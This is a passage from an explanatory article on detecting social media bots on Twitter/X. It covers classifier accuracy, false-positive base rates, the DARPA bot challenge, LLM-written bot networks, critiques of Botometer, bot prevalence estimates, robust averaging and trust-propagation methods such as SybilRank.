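The researchers labelled an account as a bot if it was suspended and failed the timing test (19,115 accounts), and as a person if it was unsuspended and passed (91,118 accounts). They left out accounts on which the two signs disagreed, such as suspended accounts with humanlike timing, so they both trained and tested the classifier on crude automation. The timing test also needs at least 30 tweets, which ruled out 88% of the suspended accounts.

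The researchers then measured 77 features of each account:

- **Account (12 features):** for example its age, its followers and how often people replied to it.
- **Content (42):** for example how many of its tweets contained links, hashtags or mentions.
- **Language (23):** mainly how much its tweets repeated one another.

The Jaccard index measures repetition by dividing the number of words two tweets share by the total number of distinct words in the two. "The buses are late again" and "the trains are late again" share four of their six distinct words, so they score 0.67. Bots scored higher than people on average because they tended to stick to one topic.

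The classifier was a random forest, which labels each account by majority vote among many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether most of an account's tweets contain links. The researchers divided the accounts into 20 parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other 19. It caught 92.67% of the bots and wrongly flagged 0.94% of the people.

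The most informative feature was the account's age, followed by two measures of how often it posted links. The bots that escaped detection used few links and hashtags and often posted quotations, much as the Facebook bots of 2011 had done, and a socialbot can easily do the same. When the researchers inspected some of the supposedly human accounts that the classifier had flagged, most looked like bots that Twitter had missed, so the true false positive rate may have been lower than 0.94%.

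### What a 1% error rate means

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of people sounds safe, but people usually far outnumber bots. Suppose a service checks 100,000 accounts with a detector that catches 92% of bots:

| Bots among the accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,600 | 950 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 460 | 995 | 32% |

If *b* is the share of bots, *r* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* the share of people it wrongly flags, the last column is:

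*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same detector is therefore mostly right about the accounts it flags in one collection and mostly wrong in another. How much this matters depends on what the service does with those accounts. Suspending 995 real users to catch 460 bots would be hard to defend. Leaving the flagged accounts' posts out of an average may do little harm, because the service still has 99% of the real users. But it could distort the average if the real users it drops have something in common. For example, a detector that looks for repetition is likely to flag a campaign's most devoted volunteers, and removing them would make the campaign look less popular than it is.

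### The DARPA contest of 2015

In a contest held by DARPA, the research agency of the US military, bots were about as rare as in the second row of that table. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes how six teams had four weeks to find bots that promoted vaccination. The data came from an earlier competition on Twitter, recorded by the company Pacific Social, so the organisers knew which accounts were bots. Of the 7,038 accounts, 39 (0.55%) were bots, but the teams did not know the number. A detector with the error rates above would have flagged about 36 bots and 70 people.

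Teams gained a point for each bot they found and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong guess. A team that found every bot also gained a point for each day left.

| Team | Bots found | Wrong guesses | Days left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimetrix | 39 | 1 | 12 | 50.75 |
| University of Southern California | 39 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
| Indiana University | 39 | 7 | 6 | 43.25 |
| IBM | 39 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
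| Boston Fusion | 39 | 9 | 5 | 41.75 |
| Georgia Tech | 38 | 56 | 0 | 24 |

The top three teams found that machine learning wasn't enough on its own, because they had too few examples of this kind of bot. They began by inspecting suspicious accounts by hand. Useful clues included stock photos, odd grammar and inconsistent profiles, such as a picture of an older bearded man on an account with a young woman's name. Sentimetrix found four bots this way, then 25 more by looking for accounts that resembled or were linked to those four. It then trained a classifier, which found the last ten.

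This worked because bots that one operator builds with the same program have similarities, and because bots often follow one another. But the contest was easier than real detection. Teams learned immediately whether each guess was right, which gave them a reliable new example each time, whereas a real service has nobody to confirm its guesses. Teams also knew the bots' topic and which side they took.

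In *Don't @ Me*, Wright and Anise (2018) collected 88 million Twitter profiles and followed links from a few bots to uncover a network of at least 15,000 that spread a cryptocurrency scam. The bots changed their behaviour over time to avoid detection.

### Bots that older detectors miss

Stefano Cresci and colleagues showed in 2017 that changes in bots can make them much harder to detect. They studied "social spambots", including almost 1,000 accounts that had promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome in 2014. These accounts had detailed profiles and looked like ordinary users. Paid volunteers recognised about 91% of traditional spambots but only 24% of the social ones. Existing classifiers also did badly. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) credits Cresci's dataset with first showing this decline.

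Cresci's team had more success when it compared accounts with one another instead of judging each alone. It wrote each account's history as a string of letters, one for every tweet, reply or retweet, and looked for accounts that shared unusually long sequences. A hundred accounts that tweet, reply and retweet in the same order for weeks are suspicious, even if each looks ordinary by itself. An operator can defeat this method by giving each bot its own random routine.

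Language models have removed another clue, clumsy writing. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described "fox8", a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts and replies, partly to promote cryptocurrency websites. They found it by searching for phrases such as "as an AI language model", which ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. The operator had posted these refusals without checking them, and the search would have found nothing if the operator had deleted them. Neither Botometer, the best-known bot detector, nor software designed to recognise AI-written text could reliably separate the fox8 accounts from people.

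### Why recent scores look so high

Some newer detectors do very well on the fox8 accounts. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined profiles, activity patterns and the output of two AI-text detectors. It correctly classified 98.46% of accounts in a dataset of the 1,140 fox8 bots and 1,140 real users, and scored 97.50% on BotSim-24, a dataset of simulated bots.

However, the profiles alone gave the same 98.46% on the fox8 data, and 99.00% on BotSim-24. Adding the accounts' posts and activity did not improve either result. One possible reason is that the real users in the fox8 dataset came from collections that other researchers had made several years earlier. The profile data included each account's opening date, so a classifier could do well partly by learning when researchers had collected an account, which would not help with a new set of accounts.

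Katyal argues that detectors should rely on an account's history, because a language model can rewrite posts but can't change when the account opened or how many people follow it. He tested this on 2,432 Twitter accounts that people had labelled by hand. He scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen bot as more suspicious than a randomly chosen person. The classifier using account history scored 0.977, while the one using the text of the profile and one tweet scored 0.830. In a separate test, he used simple rules, not a language model, to make the bots' tweets look more human, for example by removing extra links. This lowered the score for text from 0.842 to 0.785. The score for history stayed the same because he didn't alter the history.

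The argument is sensible, but the high score depends a lot on which people were in the dataset. Of these, 46% had verified accounts, which Twitter then reserved mostly for well-known people and organisations. Katyal's log-scale averages suggest that a typical person in the data had nearly 10,000 followers and a typical bot about 175. The median account in the 24-hour Twitter collection of 2022 had 99, so by follower count an ordinary user looks more like Katyal's bots than his people. Katyal also acknowledges that operators can buy old accounts.

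The published results make it possible to calculate how these detectors would do where bots are less common than in the tests, if their error rates stayed the same:

| Detector | Bots caught | People wrongly flagged | Flags that are right with 5% bots | With 0.5% bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas and colleagues (2014) | 92.7% | 0.9% | 84% | 33% |
| TRACE-Bot, on fox8 | 98.7% | 1.8% | 75% | 22% |
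| Katyal, account history | 89.1% | 5.1% | 48% | 8% |

The rows show that a detector can have 98% accuracy and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. The detectors can't be ranked from these results because each was tested on different accounts.

In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection* (2023), Chris Hays and colleagues found that decision trees with only a few yes-or-no questions scored nearly as well as complex detectors on most of the standard datasets. But a tree that worked on one dataset often failed on others. The researchers concluded that the high scores came largely from how the datasets' creators had collected and labelled the accounts. If all the bots in a dataset come from one network and all the people from another source, a detector can tell them apart by almost any difference between the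 two groups.

Detectors trained on older bots can perform poorly on unfamiliar ones. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, using data from a controlled experiment in which 225 people shared a private social network with 80 bots for five days. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread opinions while avoiding a detector. The researchers trained each of two existing detectors on three older Twitter datasets and tried them on the new accounts. Their accuracy ranged from 38.5% to 55.8%. The best result was only slightly better than the 51.3% scored by a version that called every account a bot.

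After retraining on some of the experiment's own accounts, the better of the two detectors reached 71.9%. A combination of retrained detectors reached 77.7%, and adding the participants' reports raised this to 79.5%. Retraining therefore helped far more than the reports did. Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. But retraining needs labelled examples from the campaign a service is trying to detect, and the service rarely has any at the start.

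### People labelled as bots

False positives have led to a wider dispute about bot research, because many studies relied on Botometer to decide which accounts were bots. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (2020), Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tracked its scores for 4,134 known bots and people over three months. It made many mistakes in both directions, especially with German-language accounts. The scores also changed over time, so the same account could count as a person one week and a bot the next. They concluded that most social science studies using the tool would unknowingly count many people as bots.

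In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as socialbots and found none that were. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to people who used Twitter in ordinary ways. Gallwitz and Kreil also pointed to a basic flaw in using a detector like Botometer to estimate how common bots are. If it wrongly flags 10% of people, researchers who use it on a network with no bots will report that 10% of the accounts are bots.

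Botometer's developers accept that it makes mistakes. In *Botometer 101* (2022), Yang, Ferrara and Menczer advise researchers not to treat any single cut-off score as proof and to check some accounts by hand. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci and colleagues argue that critics also go too far when they dismiss the whole field because of one tool's errors. Other detectors exist, and some accounts are known to be bots because researchers or companies have traced their operators.

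Manual inspection also misses bots. In Cresci's study, people recognised only 24% of the social spambots. This weakens the claim that none of the accounts Gallwitz and Kreil inspected were bots. Their criticism of the earlier studies still holds, because a study that calls an account a bot needs evidence, and many of the accounts belonged to identifiable people. The flaw in the calculation also remains even if some of the flagged accounts were bots. An estimate based on Botometer alone is therefore best read as a count of accounts with high scores.

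### How many bots are there?

Twitter told investors for years that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its active users. Elon Musk disputed this figure in 2022 while trying to withdraw from his purchase of the company. Onur Varol and colleagues (2017) had estimated that 9–15% of active accounts were bots. Other figures are higher still, but they count different things:

| Estimate | What it counts | Among which accounts |
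|---|---|---|
| Under 5% (Twitter) | False or spam accounts | Daily users who could see advertisements |
| 8.5% (Twitter, 2014) | Accounts whose software contacted Twitter automatically | Monthly users |
| 9–15% (Varol) | Accounts that behaved like bots, harmless or not | Active accounts that tweeted in English |
| 50% (Chu, 2012) | Apparently both bots and cyborgs | A sample of accounts |

Subrahmanian and colleagues cite the 8.5% figure as the share of accounts that are bots, but the filing's definition could include a person whose phone app fetched new tweets in the background. Freitas and colleagues cite the 50% figure as the share of accounts "associated with bots". Chu's team sorted accounts into people, bots and cyborgs, so 50% seems too high for bots alone.

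Twitter's figure and Varol's could both be right. Twitter excluded accounts it had already identified as spam, and it didn't count harmless bots as false accounts. Varol's team also studied accounts that tweeted regularly, whereas many people read Twitter without posting. If 4% of daily users were bots, and all the bots but only a quarter of the people posted, bots would make up 14% of the accounts that post.

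Twitter's estimate relied on reviewers who could see private information such as internet addresses, which should have helped them, but outsiders couldn't check their decisions. Varol's team published its method, but its estimate depended on an early version of Botometer and was therefore affected by that tool's false positives. A service can't use either figure to work out how many bots are in its own data, because an operator who wants to influence the news about one mayor will have the bots tweet about that mayor. The share of bots in the DARPA data was 0.55%, while bots wrote a third of the tweets in the Russian hashtag attack of 2011.

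### What X removes, and what outsiders can check

X can see which accounts share an internet address, a phone number or a device, so it should be able to catch bots that outside detectors cannot. In July 2026 it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts that posted automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote that using AI to reply to people "without a human in the loop runs counter to our mission". *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) reports that X posted live updates on the campaign for 24 hours.

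X removed 42,000 accounts, but that total doesn't measure how well the removals worked. If X had 500 million users, the removed accounts would be less than 0.01% of them. One user quoted by The News International welcomed the removals but still saw so many automated replies that there seemed to be "millions more left". The report includes no outside confirmation of the total and no figure for people removed by mistake. Someone who already knew one of the accounts could check that it was gone, but its absence wouldn't prove that a chatbot had run it.

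The same problem affects X's claims about foreign governments. Sunil (2026) reports in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* that X suspended the accounts, allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia, shortly before the US midterm elections. Its August announcement about Chinese bots and data centres named no accounts, as Stan points out, so Darren Linvill could check only the part shown in X's screenshots.

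Twitter used to make it easier to identify bots in collected data. From 2018, it published archives of posts from many of the state-backed operations it had removed. With a list of removed accounts, a service could delete their posts from its records and recalculate its results to see whether the bots had affected them. Without one, a service that collects posts as they appear may keep counting bots that X removed months ago.

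Removing bots can also make public opinion appear to change when it hasn't. If a hundred bots have praised a mayor every day for a year and X suspends them on a Monday, a chart of daily praise will fall on Tuesday although nobody has changed their mind.

### Giving each account less influence

Some defences work without a list of bots. The simplest is to count each account once, however often it posts. This works well against a hundred busy bots but fails against thousands that post once each.

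A service can make an attack harder by counting only accounts that existed before the topic arose. New bots then have no effect, but bots created earlier and hijacked accounts still count, and the rule also excludes real newcomers. The service could also count near-identical posts only once. That would have removed most of the nine Massachusetts bots' tweets, but an attacker can use a language model to word the same complaint in many ways. This second rule would also discard similar honest reports, which is a serious loss for an earthquake detector when hundreds of people post "earthquake!" at once.

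Trimming removes the most extreme values before taking an average. Suppose a service rates each account's view of the mayor from 0 to 10, and 20 of its 120 accounts are bots that all score 10. If it drops the highest and lowest 12 accounts, a tenth at each end, at least eight bots remain, and it also loses the mayor's 12 harshest critics, who are all real. Trimming works well against a few extreme values but poorly against a group larger than the share it removes.

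The median, the middle value when all the scores are in order, is harder to move. If bots make up a sixth of the accounts, they can shift it at most from the middle of the real scores to the 60th percentile, the score that 60% of real users are at or below. If most people rate the mayor between 4 and 6, this hardly matters. But if 55 people out of 100 give a 0 and the other 45 give a 10, adding 20 bots that give a 10 moves the median from 0 to 10. The median therefore protects a service best when people broadly agree, but political opinion is often divided.

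A service that sends alerts, such as a dengue monitor, could ignore any rise that lasts only a day, so that a brief burst of false reports would not trigger an alert. But it would then detect a real outbreak a day late, and a bot operator could get around the rule by running the bots for two days.

### Reporting the result twice

A service can publish its result with and without the accounts it suspects are bots. In the mayor example, the figure with every post included was 58.3%. If a detector caught 92 of the 100 bots and wrongly flagged 1% of people, removing the flagged accounts would lower the figure to 50.8%, close to the true 50%. Readers could see from the 7.5-point gap that the result depended heavily on suspicious accounts, even if the service couldn't prove that any particular one was a bot.

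This comparison is misleading when the bots are good at avoiding detection. If the detector caught only 30 of the 100, the second figure would be 56.2%. Readers would see a gap of about two points and might conclude that bots hardly mattered, even though the remaining error was three times as large as the gap. A small gap is reassuring only if the service has evidence that its detector works on the bots likely to be present. Both figures also include any error caused by real people who repeated what the bots said.

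The detector can also make the opposite mistake. If it flags many enthusiastic supporters, the result without them will be too low. It helps to repeat the calculation with stricter and looser definitions of a suspicious account, because a result that stays about the same is safer than one that depends on a single cut-off.

### Checking against other evidence

Surveys and official figures come from outside the platform, so bots on X can't change them directly. Gomide's team compared its dengue map with official case counts, and a forecaster can compare posts about a candidate with opinion polls. A sudden difference between the platform data and the outside figures is a reason to look for bots.

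A gap between a service's figures and the polls does not prove that bots are at work, because X's users are not a random sample of the public, and those who post about politics are not typical of X's users. A service can correct for a steady difference. If its figure for a mayor has been five points above the polls for a year, it can subtract five. But this correction would not remove the effect of bots that started later. Bots could also have caused the original five-point difference, in which case the correction would become wrong as soon as X removed them.

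The check is also least available when the service is most useful. People consult a live dengue map because official figures arrive late, so a false outbreak on the map could frighten residents before the figures disprove it. Earthquake reports are easier to check because instruments can confirm or rule out a tremor within minutes. If nobody has surveyed opinion about the mayor of a small town, there may be nothing to compare the posts with.

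### Ranking accounts by their links

Another approach ignores what accounts post and looks at who connects with them. SybilRank, which Qiang Cao and colleagues described in 2012, assumes that fake accounts can link to one another freely but find it hard to make friends with real users. Researchers call such accounts Sybils when one party controls many of them. The program gives some trust to accounts that staff have confirmed as real. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends:

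*T*ᵢ(*v*) = Σ *T*ᵢ₋₁(*u*) / deg(*u*)

Here *T*ᵢ(*v*) is account *v*'s trust after round *i*, the sum covers all of *v*'s friends *u*, and deg(*u*) is *u*'s number of friends. After a few rounds, the program divides each account's trust by its number of friends so that popular accounts have no advantage. It then ranks the results.

Suppose A, B and C are real and all friends with one another, while X, Y and Z are fakes that are also all friends. The only link between the groups is that C has accepted X. If A starts with one unit of trust, the result after two rounds is:

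| Account | Friends | Trust | Trust per friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.417 | 0.208 |
| B | 2 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| C | 3 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| X | 3 | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| Y and Z | 2 each | 0 | 0 |

A service can look for bots by spreading trust from known real accounts to their friends, round by round, and then ranking every account by its trust per friend. If a group of fake accounts has only one link to the real ones, the fakes rank last because little trust has crossed that link. The program has to stop early, since after many rounds every account would have the same trust per friend.

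Tuenti, a Spanish social network, tried SybilRank on its own accounts. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of those that staff inspected after user reports. This is much better evidence than a score on a research dataset, because Tuenti's staff checked real accounts on a working network.

Infiltration undermines the assumption that bots have few links to real users. If A and B also accepted X in the example, the values for Y and Z would rise from 0 to 0.033, compared with 0.059 for B and C. The 102 bots in the Facebook experiment befriended an average of 30 real users each, so the assumption did not hold for them.

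Yazan Boshmaf, who had led that experiment, helped design Íntegro (2015) to deal with this. It first predicts which real users are likely to have accepted a fake, much as Wagner's team tried to predict who would respond to a bot. It then reduces the trust that passes through those users' links. In the example, it might classify C as someone who accepts strangers and let very little trust through to X. This prediction is harder to defeat than one about the bots, because an operator can disguise the bots but can't control how their victims behave. It also only needs to be more accurate than guessing. In tests at Tuenti, Íntegro was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank.

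Íntegro is less effective if its predictions miss the people who accepted the bots, or if so many people accept them that careful users become rare. Neither program is likely to catch a hijacked account, because it keeps the links its owner made. Both can also give a low rank to real users who have just joined or who belong to a community with few links to the trusted accounts.

These methods fit Twitter less well than Tuenti or Facebook, because following someone on Twitter doesn't require their consent. A service could count only pairs of accounts that follow each other, but many people follow back out of courtesy. Subrahmanian and colleagues report that no team in the DARPA contest found existing methods of this kind useful. An outside service also needs a map of who follows whom, which is much harder to obtain than posts under X's current terms. X already has that map, so it can use these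 methods far more easily than the services that depend on its data.
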